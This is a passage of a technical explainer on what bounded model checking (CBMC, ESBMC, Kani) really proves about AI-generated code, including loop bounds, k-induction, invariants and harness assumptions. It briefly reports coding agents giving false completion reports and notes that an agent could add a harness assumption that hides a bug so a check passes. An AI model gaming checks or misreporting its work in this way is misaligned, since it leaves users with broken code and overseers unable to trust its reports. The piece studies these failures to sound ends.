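# What Bounded and Partial Verification of AI-Generated Code Establishes

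## What a code checker proves when it reports "verified"

Formal verification uses mathematical logic and a computer to prove that a program behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers long reserved it for systems whose failure could do serious harm, such as flight controllers, processors and cryptographic libraries. Interest has widened because language models now write code faster than people can read it, and because a proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test.

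When a check succeeds, CBMC, a checker for C programs, prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". Kani, a checker for Rust that engineers at Amazon Web Services built on top of CBMC, prints much the same. The proof covers only a chosen statement about the program, for executions up to some length, on some set of inputs, with simplified stand-ins for the rest of the system. Papers and coding agents usually report this result as "verified", which most people would read as "this program is correct", but any of those limits can cause the check to miss a real defect.

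### A function with one defect

The C function below is an invented example of code that handles incoming messages in a network program. Each message is an array of bytes. The first byte gives the length of the payload, and the function copies that many bytes into the caller's buffer and returns the length.

```c
int decode(const uint8_t *msg, size_t n, uint8_t *out)
{
    uint8_t len = msg[0];
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
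        out[i] = msg[i + 1];
    return len;
}
```

The parameter `n` holds the size of the message, and `out` points to an array of 16 bytes. The value of `len` comes from the message's first byte, so it can be anything from 0 to 255, and the function never compares it with 16. If it is 17 or more, the 17th iteration of the loop writes to `out[16]`, one byte past the end of the array. C does not prevent this write, which overwrites whatever lies next in memory. Someone who controls the message can control up to 239 of the overwritten bytes.

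A checker cannot start from `decode` alone, because it also needs a definition of the function's possible inputs. A *harness* is a small program that provides this. It creates arbitrary inputs, restricts them where necessary, calls the code under check and asserts the conditions that must hold.

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>
int decode(const uint8_t *msg, size_t n, uint8_t *out);
void harness(void)
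{
    uint8_t msg[256];        /* no initial value: any 256 bytes */
    uint8_t out[16];
    size_t n = sizeof msg;
    decode(msg, n, out);
}
```

The harness above looks like a unit test with the test data missing. CBMC's training guide introduces the idea the same way, starting with an ordinary test that sets `x` to 1 and then deleting the initial value. CBMC treats a variable without an initial value as if it could hold any value of its type, so the edited test covers every integer. In the harness, `msg` likewise stands for every possible 256-byte message. We chose that size because the furthest byte `decode` can read is `msg[255]`, so every read is safe and only the writes to `out` can go wrong.

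A *property* is a precise claim about program behaviour, and the one to prove here is that no write lands outside `out`. The harness has no line for it because CBMC can generate such checks itself, one for each array or pointer access. An engineer can add other properties by hand, such as `assert(len <= 16)`. The *specification* is the full set of properties that define what the program must do, and a single property is seldom enough. A version of `decode` that copied nothing and always returned 0 would be useless, but it would still satisfy the property that no write lands outside `out`.

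Three more choices determine the scope of the check. An *input assumption* is a condition in the harness that excludes some inputs. In the CBMC guide, a function assigns each number from 0 to 99 to a quartile, and its harness assumes that `x` lies between 0 and 24, so the proof covers only the first quartile. An *unwinding bound* is the largest number of times the checker follows a loop or a recursive call. For `decode`, 255 iterations cover every length byte. An *environment model* is simplified code, or a contract, that replaces a called function, a library, the operating system or the hardware during the check. `decode` calls nothing, but if it fetched its own message from the network, the harness would need a model of the network.

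Such choices are common. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 harnesses and their settings from 24 open-source C and Rust projects. Of these harnesses, 63% restricted the inputs, 54% set loop bounds and 31.2% replaced functions with models.

### The question that the solver answers

CBMC and Kani work by *bounded model checking* (BMC). The tool encodes all executions up to a fixed length as a logical formula, adds the negation of the property, and passes the result to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. In the notation of Kolyakov and colleagues, lightly simplified, the solver looks for an execution *t* that satisfies

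**E(b,M)(t) ∧ ¬P(t)**

An execution *t* records the values of all the program's variables throughout one run. The bound is *b*, the environment model is *M* and the property is *P*. E(b,M)(t) is true when the program could make run *t* within that bound and model, on inputs that the harness permits. ¬P(t) is true when the property fails on that run. The solver searches for an execution that makes both true.

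Jackson (2023), in *The CBMC bounded model checker for C*, a lecture for students at Edinburgh, derives such a formula step by step. The tool copies the loop body as many times as the bound permits and puts each copy inside an `if`. It gives every assignment a fresh variable name, so that "set `p` to `p` times `m`" becomes the equation p2 = p1 · m1. It then joins the equations with "and". For `decode`, the copy of the loop body numbered *i* runs only if i < len, and its write is bad only if i ≥ 16. Leaving out the equations for the copied bytes, which have no bearing on this property, the formula comes down to

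len = msg[0] ∧ [ (0 < len ∧ 0 ≥ 16) ∨ … ∨ (16 < len ∧ 16 ≥ 16) ∨ … ∨ (254 < len ∧ 254 ≥ 16) ]

The first sixteen brackets can never be true, but the bracket for i = 16 is true whenever `len` is at least 17. The formula is therefore *satisfiable*, and the solver returns values that satisfy it, such as a message whose first byte is 17. The checker converts those values into a *counterexample*, a concrete execution that violates the property, which an engineer can follow line by line. The values need not be the smallest that cause a violation. In the CBMC guide, a program reads from a 20-character buffer without checking the index, and the trace shows index 21, although 20 would already be too large.

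Now suppose that a programmer adds `if (len > 16) return -1;` before the loop. Every remaining bracket then requires a number that is at least 16 but smaller than `len`, which is now at most 16. No values satisfy this, so the solver reports *unsatisfiable*. That result is much stronger than "the search found nothing". *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for the solver cvc5, explains that it means no interpretation of the symbols satisfies the formula. The solver derives a contradiction that rules out all the 256-byte messages at once, because trying them one by one would be infeasible. Some solvers, including cvc5, can also print a proof of the result for another program to check.

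If no execution satisfies both halves of the formula, then every execution that satisfies the first half also satisfies the property. In plain words: **for every execution allowed by these bounds, inputs and models, P holds.**

When a bounded model checker reports "verified", the word is short for that sentence, which is an implication and covers only executions that meet the stated conditions. According to CBMC's manual page in the Debian archive, the tool proves that an assertion cannot fail "within a given number of loop iterations". Narrower conditions leave fewer executions for the solver to search, so a successful result is easier to get. If no execution reaches the property, the check succeeds vacuously. Later sections each change one condition so that a checker wrongly accepts `decode`.

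A counterexample also depends on the conditions. If a model of a component permits behaviour that the real component never shows, the solver can return a violation that could not happen. *Decalage* (2026), an experiment on code from small language models, reports this problem with ESBMC, another bounded model checker for C and C++. Most of the violations that ESBMC found were in its own simplified versions of the C++ library, not in the generated code.

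### When there is no answer

A solver can also return *unknown*. The possible reasons listed in cvc5's *UnknownExplanation* include a procedure that is incomplete for that kind of formula, a limit on time or memory, and a feature the solver doesn't support. A *timeout* is an unknown result caused by reaching the time limit. An unknown result, whatever its cause, does not establish whether the property holds.

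A long search that finds no bug should not be treated as even weak evidence that code is safe. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, a loop of three statements that runs at most 93 times on 64-bit numbers. A bound of 94 covers every execution, but the check still did not finish within an hour. The delay came from the amount of 64-bit arithmetic in the formula, which made it large, and had nothing to do with whether the code was correct.

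In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran ESBMC on 8,918 C++ solutions to programming-contest tasks, 7,223 from three older open-weight language models and 1,695 from people. They used a loop bound of 10 and a time limit of 60 seconds. ESBMC found a violation in 2,058 programs and reported success for 1,501. It timed out on 3,036, could not parse 2,315 and aborted on 8. It would be true to say that the checker found no violation in 6,860 programs, but fewer than a quarter of those have even a bounded proof.

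Careful researchers distinguish these outcomes. *Decalage* has separate columns for "timeout" and "unsupported". *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also classifies a success as inconclusive if the checker had no conditions to check.

### Testing, bounded checking, static analysis and deductive proof

Testing runs the real program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expects. A test of `decode` with a five-byte payload passes, which shows that the function handles that message. Random testing would soon produce a length above 16, since 239 of the 256 possible values are too large. The bad write might corrupt memory without any visible failure, but tools called sanitizers add checks to the running program that catch such writes. Testing can use the real compiler, libraries and operating system, but it doesn't cover inputs that nobody ran. Ma,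 Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had the model Claude Opus 4.8 repair 500 real software issues and found that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed.

Bounded model checking covers all inputs that the harness permits, up to the bound, and returns a concrete counterexample when the property fails. It requires little more than a harness. Its findings overlap little with those of tests. On the 4,962 programs that Mahmud and colleagues could check with both methods, sanitizers flagged 657 and the bounded model checker ESBMC flagged 1,280, with only 120 in common. This must be partly because a sanitizer detects errors only on paths that a test executes, while ESBMC follows paths that no test took but does not fully explore long loops.

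Sound static analysis computes a set of values wide enough to include everything that could happen, without following individual executions. For `decode`, it would determine that `len` lies between 0 and 255, so `i` can reach 254, and it would warn about the write to `out[i]`. It needs no loop bound. "Sound" means that the analysis never reports a property as holding when it fails in the program model that the analysis assumes. It can raise false alarms, because the computed set may contain values that never occur in practice. Many popular static analysis tools do not guarantee soundness. The two that Mahmud and colleagues used, cppcheck and clang-tidy, look for suspicious patterns, so a clean run of either proves nothing.

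Deductive proof covers executions of any length. The engineer writes a *function contract*, with a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that the function then guarantees. Each loop also needs an invariant, a condition that stays true from one iteration to the next. A verifier then checks the code against the contract and invariants. On `decode`, the proof would stall at the write, which requires i < 16, because only i < len is known. A stalled proof usually comes without a counterexample, as Sun and colleagues point out, so the engineer has to work out whether the code, the contract or the invariant is wrong. Delmas and colleagues say this kind of work is why deductive tools for Rust are still used mainly by specialists.

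The same tool can give a bounded or an unbounded guarantee, so its name alone does not show which one it gave. Given contracts and loop invariants, Kani can prove statements without a bound. ESBMC's k-induction mode does something similar, but a result from either this mode or bounded model checking (BMC) alone can be reported as "verified by ESBMC". The survey *ESBMC* (2026) distinguishes a k-induction proof, which holds for all execution lengths, from a BMC-only result, which is a partial guarantee within the bound.

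### Why the label matters more for generated code

When an engineer writes a harness for a colleague's function, two people have thought about what inputs the function may receive. With generated code, one model may write the function, the harness and the summary of the result. In the system that Sun and colleagues built, language-model agents propose the contracts, choose which checks to switch on, set the loop bounds and time limits, and decide which functions to replace with stand-ins. Their design tests the agents' proposals in several ways, and the solver is as reliable as ever, but it checks the code only under the assumptions it is given. A model that wrote `decode` on the assumption that payloads never exceed 16 bytes could easily build the same assumption into the harness, and the check would then miss the defect. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes this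 point about tests, which stop being independent evidence once the same AI writes them along with the code, and it applies equally to harnesses.

Two experiments suggest that AI-written specifications often omit required behaviour. When Ma and colleagues gave an agent a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. An agent that had to write its own specification did no better than one without any, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method for generating programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one standard set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny proved properties such as termination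 without any stated result to prove. The paper traces the missing postconditions to the original method's prompt format.

An agent's summary of its work may be all that anyone reads, and it can be wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-written code, while 41% often saw agents claim completion with parts missing or broken. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Neither study looked at formal verification in particular, so the error rate for reports of "verified" remains unknown. One case in the second study is similar, however. An agent tested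 a plugin against a mock client, which is a kind of environment model, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when run with the real services.

Even an honest summary can omit the conditions on a verdict, because the tools print them separately. The sample output in Kani's *Verification results* lists 786 checks, none of which failed. However, 41 of them were unreachable, meaning that no execution reached them, and a separate test of whether a certain situation can arise came out negative. The last line reads "VERIFICATION:- SUCCESSFUL", and an agent that copies only that line into its report omits both of these facts.

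## Limits on loop iterations and recursion depth

A solver needs a finite formula, so a bounded model checker follows each loop only up to a limit. A successful result covers either every execution the harness permits or only those that stay within the limit, depending on how the checker treats executions that would exceed it.

### How a checker unrolls a loop

*Unrolling* is the step that turns a loop into guarded copies of its body. With a limit of eight, the loop in `decode` becomes the following, with six of the copies left out:

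```c
size_t i = 0;
if (i < len) {
    out[i] = msg[i + 1]; i++;
    if (i < len) {
        out[i] = msg[i + 1]; i++;
        /* ... six more nested copies ... */
                /* the limit: what if i < len still holds? */
    }
}
```

The copies are nested because a second iteration can happen only after a first. Together they reproduce exactly every execution with at most eight iterations. The innermost line has to handle executions that would continue to a ninth iteration, usually in one of two ways.

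An *unwinding assumption* is the line `assume(!(i < len))`. It removes from the search any execution that still has iterations left, and the verdict does not show that it did so. DePaul University's lecture slide *CBMC Algorithm* unrolls a small loop three times and ends with `if (i<y) { assume (false); }`, which discards every run that needs a fourth iteration.

The line `assert(!(i < len))` is an *unwinding assertion*, an additional property for the solver to check. It fails if any permitted execution needs a ninth iteration. A failure means only that the bound was too small to decide whether the program has a bug.

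An assumption at the limit can also leave all the code after the loop unchecked. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, part of the documentation for CBMC and its sister tools, gives an example in which a loop runs 10,000 times and the next line is `assert(0)`, which fails on every real run. With a small bound, no execution reaches that line, so a checker that drops long executions reports no failure. CBMC's `--partial-loops` option avoids this by letting an execution leave the loop early and continue, but the resulting counterexample may describe a run that is impossible in the real program.

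The checker handles recursion the same way, replacing each call with a copy of the function up to a maximum depth. Suppose a payload could contain another message and `decode` called itself to read it. With a depth limit of three, the checker would either ignore all messages with deeper nesting or report a failure because such messages exist, depending on whether the line at the limit is an assumption or an assertion.

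### `decode` with bounds of 8, 16 and 17

The bounds here count executions of the loop body. With a bound of 8 and an unwinding assumption, the solver gets only the first eight brackets of the earlier formula:

len = msg[0] ∧ [ (0 < len ∧ 0 ≥ 16) ∨ … ∨ (7 < len ∧ 7 ≥ 16) ]

None of these bracketed conditions can be true, so the checker reports success on a function with a serious memory error. It followed the execution to the end only for length bytes from 0 to 8. For the other 247 values, it examined the first eight writes and dropped the rest of the execution. These include all 239 values that overflow the buffer.

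With an unwinding assertion, the formula has one more bracket, because Delmas and colleagues describe unwinding assertions as going into the same disjunction as the other checks:

len = msg[0] ∧ [ (0 < len ∧ 0 ≥ 16) ∨ … ∨ (7 < len ∧ 7 ≥ 16) ∨ **(8 < len)** ]

A length of 9 makes the last bracket true, so the same run now fails. A nine-byte payload is harmless because it fits into `out`, but the failure correctly shows that the check stopped too early to support a verdict.

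A bound of 17 adds the condition (16 < len ∧ 16 ≥ 16), which is true for any length of 17 or more. The solver returns a message that causes a write to `out[16]`, whether or not the unwinding assertion is on. A bounded checker can therefore be good at finding bugs even with the assertion off, because the executions it drops don't affect whether an overflow it finds is real.

We now add the earlier repair, `if (len > 16) return -1;`, and use a bound of 16 with the unwinding assertion. All sixteen brackets for the writes are false, as before, and the extra bracket, 16 < len, contradicts the new check. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. This time the success covers every execution of the harness, because runs with lengths from 0 to 16 finish the loop within the bound, and runs with lengths from 17 to 255 return before the loop.

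### Defaults and counting in CBMC, ESBMC and Kani

All three tools now use unwinding assertions in an ordinary run with a fixed bound, but a user can switch CBMC's off. According to Debian's *cbmc* manual page, CBMC has generated them by default since version 6.0. The flag `--no-unwinding-assertions` removes them, and unwinding assertions can't be combined with `--cover`, which generates tests for coverage. Anyone reading an old CBMC log therefore needs the version as well as the command. The CProver manual's page on unwinding, last changed in February 2026, still presents the assertions as optional. A separate page of that manual lists a bound without unwinding assertions among the options that are unsound by design and trigger a warning, so the full log should contain that warning even though the last line doesn't.

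ESBMC's *Usage* page states that soundness requires an unwinding assertion after each loop. Its example is a loop that counts an arbitrary positive number down to zero. With `--unwind 3`, the check fails on the unwinding assertion, although the program's own assertion is true. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* page explains that the bug-hunting mode, `--falsification`, replaces unwinding assertions with assumptions, which is acceptable because that mode never claims a proof.

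Kani first tries to unroll every loop completely, which may never finish. An engineer can limit the unrolling with `#[kani::unwind(n)]`, and Kani then adds one unwinding assertion per loop. In Kani's tutorial *Loops, unwinding, and bounds*, a bound of 1 on a loop that needs a higher bound produces one failed check and 66 "undetermined" ones. This label is helpful because readers can't mistake "undetermined" for "passed".

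Certora's smart-contract prover offers the same choice. According to its *Loop Unrolling* documentation, the default "pessimistic" mode reports a violation if a loop may exceed the iteration limit. The "optimistic" mode ignores executions that exceed the limit, and the documentation calls this mode unsound.

The limit passed to `--unwind` is usually one more than the number of iterations. CBMC counts jumps back to the top of the loop, and a loop with the condition `i < 100` evaluates that condition 101 times, so the manual gives 101 as the necessary limit. CBMC's training page *Loop unwinding* likewise uses `--unwind 11` for loops of ten iterations. An engineer would set the limit to 17 to cover the sixteen iterations of the repaired `decode`.

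Kani's tutorial gives the same rule but warns that loops with `break` or `continue` may need two or three more. ESBMC's usage page states no rule, but in its countdown example with `--unwind 3`, the trace shows two decrements before the unwinding assertion fails, which suggests that ESBMC also needs a bound one higher than the number of iterations. If the bound is too low, the check fails and the user has to try again, but only when unwinding assertions are on. Otherwise the tool silently skips the longest executions, where off-by-one errors in array code tend to appear.

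### A bounded check can be complete

For many programs, bounded verification is complete. If the unwinding assertions all pass, no execution of the harness is longer than the bound, so a larger bound would add nothing. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the guarantee for such a program unconditional. When an unwinding assertion can't be discharged, the guarantee extends only to the bound. Fixed-size loops are common in low-level C, such as the 256-coefficient loops in the encryption code checked in that paper.

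The proof is complete only for the harness, though. Kani's tutorial recommends choosing a maximum input size, guessing a bound, raising the bound until the unwinding assertion passes, and reducing the input size if the check takes too long. This procedure always ends with a passing assertion, because the last step shortens the loop until the check is fast enough. The tutorial's example covers buffers of up to 10 elements, and it says a new bug could appear at 11. In the harness for `decode`, the 256-byte message doesn't restrict the result, because a one-byte length can't require a longer message. An 8-byte message would have required an assumption about `len`, which would have moved the limit from the loop bound to the inputs, and unwinding assertions don't check limits on inputs.

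An input size that seems large enough for one program can be too small for another. According to the Kani tutorial, parsers often behave strangely only on inputs longer than 10 to 20 characters, yet some proofs already scale badly at five iterations.

Comparing two versions of a program has the same weakness, which matters when a language model has rewritten the code. Alive2 checks whether an optimised or edited program still behaves like the original, up to an unrolling limit. *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation* (Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a test on a pair of nested loops that update an array and an edited version that updates only the first two elements. At any limit below 3, Alive2 reports that the two seem to be equivalent, because the difference appears in the third iteration of the inner loop. Alive2 inserts what the paper calls assertions at the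 limit, but they exclude longer paths from the check, so in the terms used here they are unwinding assumptions.

### FormAI: reading a label for "no violation found"

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues released the FormAI dataset in 2023 and a second version in 2024. Both versions contain C programs written by language models and labeled based on ESBMC's results.

A "vulnerable" label is stronger evidence than a result with no violation, because it rests on a counterexample that remains valid at any larger bound. The counterexample could still be wrong if ESBMC's model of the C library is flawed. If ESBMC finds no violation, it has checked the program only up to the bound. To tell whether that result is a complete proof for the program, a reader also needs to know whether the run used unwinding assertions and whether they passed.

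If such a pipeline checked `decode` and its harness with a bound of 8 and no unwinding assertions, it would report no violation up to the bound. If someone then relabeled that result "secure" and used it to train a vulnerability detector, the detector would be trained to classify this overflow as safe. Comparisons between language models could also be misleading, because a model whose bugs appear late in long loops would look better than one whose bugs appear immediately. The share of programs with a violation is best read as a minimum.

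### What VIVERRA's "verified" comments promise

*VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) puts the bound next to each result, which is a real improvement on writing only "verified". Its tool, also called VIVERRA, uses a language model to generate a C program and assertions about it, then checks the assertions with CBMC and ESBMC. It translates the assertions that pass into English and writes them into the program as comments marked `//FACT [k=5]`, where `k` is the bound.

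The paper defines a *k-bounded execution* as one that goes back to the top of each loop at most *k* times. An assertion with condition φ at line *l* of function *f* is a *k-bounded invariant* of a program if φ is true at that line on every *k*-bounded execution. VIVERRA calls such an assertion verified. If VIVERRA can't prove an assertion alone, it tries again while assuming all the earlier assertions. If that succeeds, it adds the tag `cond` and lists the assertions that the result depends on. That list can include assertions that failed their own check, so a conditional result should be read together with its conditions.

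A program with loops of up to 100 iterations would fail its unwinding assertions at a bound of 5. VIVERRA avoids this by having the language model reduce the constants that control the loops until none runs more than five times. The checkers then examine the reduced program, but the comments go into the original, and the tag also doesn't show that the two programs differ.

The unwinding assertions can therefore all pass, and the result can be complete, for a program that differs from the one delivered. Suppose that `decode` had a second limit on its loop, a constant `MAX_LEN` set to 255. If `MAX_LEN` is reduced to 5 for the check, the loop never reaches `out[16]`, and the assertion `i < 16` passes. The developer receives the version with 255, which still contains the overflow, with a comment stating that the index stays below 16. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking can remove executions,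 so a fact that held in the check may fail in the delivered program. They describe the comments as bounded evidence.

The evaluation of VIVERRA covered 17 tasks, including a Sudoku solver, a log filter and the simplex algorithm, using the model GPT-5.1, a bound of 5 and a limit of 60 seconds per solver. The model wrote 514 assertions. The checkers proved 474 outright and 5 conditionally, and left 35 unproved. Fourteen of the 35 came from one task, where the checker handled certain operators imprecisely and so produced false counterexamples. Total checking time per task ranged from 2.4 seconds to almost 35 minutes. Sudoku took the longest because its rules tie rows, columns and blocks together.

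A proof rate of 92% doesn't measure how strict the assertions are. In the paper's bubble-sort example, the English property is that a counter equals the number of swaps made. The matching assertion checks that `*total_swaps` equals `local_total_swaps` directly after the line that copies one into the other, so it would pass even if the program failed to count half of its swaps. The second assertion, that the array ends up sorted, is far more useful because it would catch a broken sort on the small arrays that the reduced program handles.

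The paper also has a user study with 400 completed tasks. Crowdworkers with a background in information technology answered ten multiple-choice questions about programs, with or without the comments. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight questions and the same on the other two. On one question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%, although people took longer to answer. This is good evidence that people read the comments and can use them. But each question was built around a verified assertion, so the annotated program contained the answer in plain English. The study didn't test whether developers notice a bug that the comments don't mention, or whether they trust the rest of the program too much, a danger discussed in the paper.

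### How cost grows with the bound

VIVERRA shrinks programs because large bounds are expensive. Frânculescu (2026), in *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC*, a bachelor's thesis, ran CBMC 6.8.0 on the same small programs at increasing bounds. For bubble sort, which has one loop inside another, the results were:

| Bound | Time (s) | Memory (MB) | Clauses in the formula |
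|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 19 | 20,277 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 45 | 128,351 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 142 | 638,709 |
| 50 | 6.47 | 845 | 4,543,771 |
| 100 | 32.58 | 3,393 | 19,684,749 |

Raising the bound from 10 to 100 multiplied the time by about 150 and the memory by 75. Most of this increase came from nested loops, where a bound ten times higher produces a hundred times as many copies of the inner body. The increase for binary search was only about ninefold. A real binary search needs very few steps because it halves the range each time, but the checker still copied the loop body for every step the bound allowed. The time and memory needed for a check therefore depend on how the loops are structured in the source code, and the program's running time is a poor guide to them. These measurements come from small programs on a single laptop-class machine, so the thesis is more useful for the pattern than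 for the exact times.

Function calls enlarge the formula further. Wang and colleagues note that a function with a loop of *N* iterations, called from *K* places, adds about *N* × *K* copies of the loop body. On their synthetic benchmark with ten iterations and ten calls, ESBMC took 42 seconds, and with twenty iterations it exceeded the two-minute limit. On a standard post-quantum encryption routine with loops of 256 iterations, neither ESBMC nor CBMC finished within ten minutes with everything unrolled. Both finished when function contracts replaced the repeated bodies.

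Setting a separate bound for each loop helps if only one loop needs many iterations. In the example from Jelvani and colleagues, one pass of the outer loop and three of the inner loop expose the difference, which requires three copies of the inner body. A bound of 3 on both loops would require nine copies. CBMC's `--unwindset` option sets bounds for individual loops. The starter kit described in CBMC's *What is loop unwinding?* uses a general bound of 1, and the guide recommends raising it for individual loops.

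### Finding a bound that is large enough

A bounded check covers every state a program can reach if its bound is a *completeness threshold*, a bound beyond which the program reaches no new states. For a loop that always ends, the largest possible number of iterations is a safe choice, which is 255 for the original `decode` and 16 for the repaired version. Engineers seldom have to prove by hand that the bound is large enough, because a passing unwinding assertion proves it.

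The method works only if a threshold exists and the solver can handle it. A server loop that waits for requests forever has no threshold unless its states start to repeat. Kani's greatest-common-divisor example has one, but the solver still could not handle it. That threshold is also specific to 64-bit integers, so changing the type means recalculating it. A loop that counts down from an arbitrary 64-bit number has a threshold of about 18 quintillion, which is far too large to be practical.

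### k-induction

*k-induction* can prove a property for loops of any length while unrolling only a few iterations. ESBMC's version makes up to three checks for *k* = 1, then for *k* = 2, and so on:

- The **base case** searches for a violation within *k* unrollings. If there is one, the program has a bug and the procedure stops.
- The **forward condition** checks the unwinding assertions. If they pass, *k* was enough for every loop, and the base case has already covered the whole program.
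- The **inductive step** starts from an arbitrary point in the loop. It gives every variable that the loop changes an arbitrary value, assumes that the property held for the preceding iterations, and checks whether it must hold for the next one.

A program is correct if the base case finds no violation and either of the other two checks succeeds. On the original `decode`, the base case eventually finds the write to `out[16]`. On the repaired version, the inductive step can succeed almost at once. The loop changes `i` but not `len`, so `i` becomes arbitrary while `len` is still at most 16. The loop writes only when `i < len`, so `i < 16` at every write. This argument uses one iteration and would work equally well for a buffer of 16 million bytes.

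The inductive step can fail on a correct program because it starts from an arbitrary state, which the program may never reach. If the property fails from an unreachable state, the procedure moves on to a larger *k* or runs out of time. A failed inductive step is therefore not evidence of a bug. When verification succeeds, ESBMC logs which check succeeded, in a line such as "Solution found by the inductive step (k = 2)".

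That line comes from an example on ESBMC's usage page. A comment in the code describes a loop invariant, but the code states it with `__VERIFIER_assume`, so the checker assumes it without proving it. The assumed facts seem harmless in that program. If one of them were false, the assumption would exclude the executions that contradict it, and the successful result would apply only to the rest.

### Loop invariants

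A checked loop invariant avoids this trap. The tool has to prove that the invariant is true before the loop and that each iteration preserves it. After that, it can throw the loop away and keep two facts: the invariant holds, and the loop condition is false. Pirzada and colleagues use this small program as an example, where *n* and *k* are arbitrary numbers that are not negative:

```c
i = 0; j = 0;
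while (i <= n) { i = i + 1; j = j + i; }
assert(i + j + k > 2 * n);
```

The invariant i ≥ 0 is true, but on its own it is too weak to rule out i = 2, n = 1 and j = k = 0 after the loop. That state violates the assertion. The real program never ends in that state, so the counterexample is false.

The second invariant, j ≥ i, is true at first because both variables start at 0. Each iteration raises *i* by one and then adds the new *i* to *j*. Since j ≥ i and i ≥ 0, the old *j* was not negative, so the new *j* is at least as large as the new *i*. After the loop, *i* is at least n + 1, and so is *j*. Their sum is at least 2n + 2, so the assertion holds for every *n*. The proof of j ≥ i relies on i ≥ 0, so the order in which a tool tries the two invariants can matter.

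Kani implements this idea as loop contracts. It runs the loop body twice in one query, first from the real starting state and then from an arbitrary state that satisfies the invariant. With an invariant, Kani checked the greatest-common-divisor function in 0.54 seconds.

However, the faster proof establishes a weaker result. The bounded harness checked whether the returned number divides both inputs. The contract that Kani proved requires only a result greater than zero, which a function that always returned 1 would also satisfy. The invariant implies the stronger property, but the solver couldn't complete the last step. Delmas and colleagues acknowledge this, and the case is a good reason to compare the properties before preferring an unbounded proof to a bounded one. A loop contract also doesn't prove that the loop ends unless the engineer specifies a quantity that decreases with each iteration.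 Kani prints a warning if this quantity is missing.

Contracts can handle recursion in a similar way. Kani assumes that the inner calls satisfy the function's contract and proves that the outer call then does too, so the proof covers every recursion depth. It doesn't check that a recursive function terminates, and it rejects mutually recursive functions.

### Invariants proposed by a language model

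Finding the invariant is the hard part, and language models are well suited to it because a prover can check each guess. Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*, were early to build this into a bounded model checker, ESBMC. They asked GPT-3.5 for candidate invariants and passed them to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. ESBMC then replaced the loop with only the candidates that Vampire had proved, so a bad guess could waste time but could not cause a false statement to be proved. If Vampire proved none of the candidates, the attempt ended without falling back on unrolling.

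The evaluation used 133 small benchmark programs, each with a single loop and at most 53 lines. The best of six configurations verified 79 programs, and 101 were verified by at least one of the six. The figure of 101 assumes that someone picks the right configuration for every program, so 79 is the fairer figure to compare with other methods. Plain unrolling in ESBMC verified 16 and k-induction 46, while SeaHorn, an established verifier that used no language model, verified 115. Even 79 is a large gain over unrolling, and the language model was weak by current standards. Without a filter, syntax errors invalidated roughly two thirds to three quarters of its attempts.

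ESBMC's listed features now include model-assisted invariant generation for loops too long to unroll. Better models should find more invariants, but the prover will still need to check each one, because a plausible but false invariant would otherwise enter the proof as an assumption.

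## Input assumptions in the harness and proofs that check nothing

One extra line in the harness can exclude every input that triggers a bug. The checker then reports success and all the unwinding assertions pass, because they don't test whether the harness permits the right inputs.

### How an assumption changes the formula

An engineer writes an input assumption as `__CPROVER_assume(A)` in CBMC and as `kani::assume(A)` in Kani. In the formula used so far, these assumptions were part of E(b,M). Written separately, they turn the solver's task into a search for an execution *t* that satisfies

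**A(t) ∧ E(b,M)(t) ∧ ¬P(t)**

If no such execution exists, P holds on every execution that satisfies A. An execution that violates A makes the formula false even if it corrupts memory, so the solver cannot return it. The verdict is the same whether the program handles inputs outside A correctly or crashes on all of them.

Many assumptions are harmless and necessary. The CProver manual's *Modeling with Assumptions* uses one to create a number from 1 to 100, because C has no integer type with that range. It also describes two ways an assumption can be weaker than intended. An assumption affects only properties that come later in the program, and assuming that an arbitrary element `a[x]` is not negative still lets the solver choose a negative `a[y]`. Both mistakes produce false counterexamples, which an engineer will look into, but an assumption that is too strong makes the verification succeed,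 and the engineer usually stops investigating.

Here is the harness for `decode` with one new line:

```c
void harness(void)
{
    uint8_t msg[256];
    uint8_t out[16];
    __CPROVER_assume(msg[0] <= 16);      /* new */
    decode(msg, sizeof msg, out);
}
```

The formula for the original, defective function becomes

len = msg[0] ∧ **msg[0] ≤ 16** ∧ [ (0 < len ∧ 0 ≥ 16) ∨ … ∨ (16 < len ∧ 16 ≥ 16) ∨ … ∨ (254 < len ∧ 254 ≥ 16) ]

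This is the same contradiction that the repair `if (len > 16) return -1;` produced, so CBMC reports success. The unwinding assertion also passes with a bound of 16 iterations, because no permitted message needs more. The check covers 17 of the 256 possible first bytes, and the other 239 are exactly the ones that overflow the buffer.

An assumption in the harness and a repair to the program have the same effect on the solver's result, but only the repair changes the program that people run.

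Someone might write such a line because a protocol document limits payloads to 16 bytes, or because the counterexample with a 17-byte payload looks unrealistic. A coding agent told to make the check pass can also add it, since adding an assumption is less work than finding the defect.

### Contradictory assumptions

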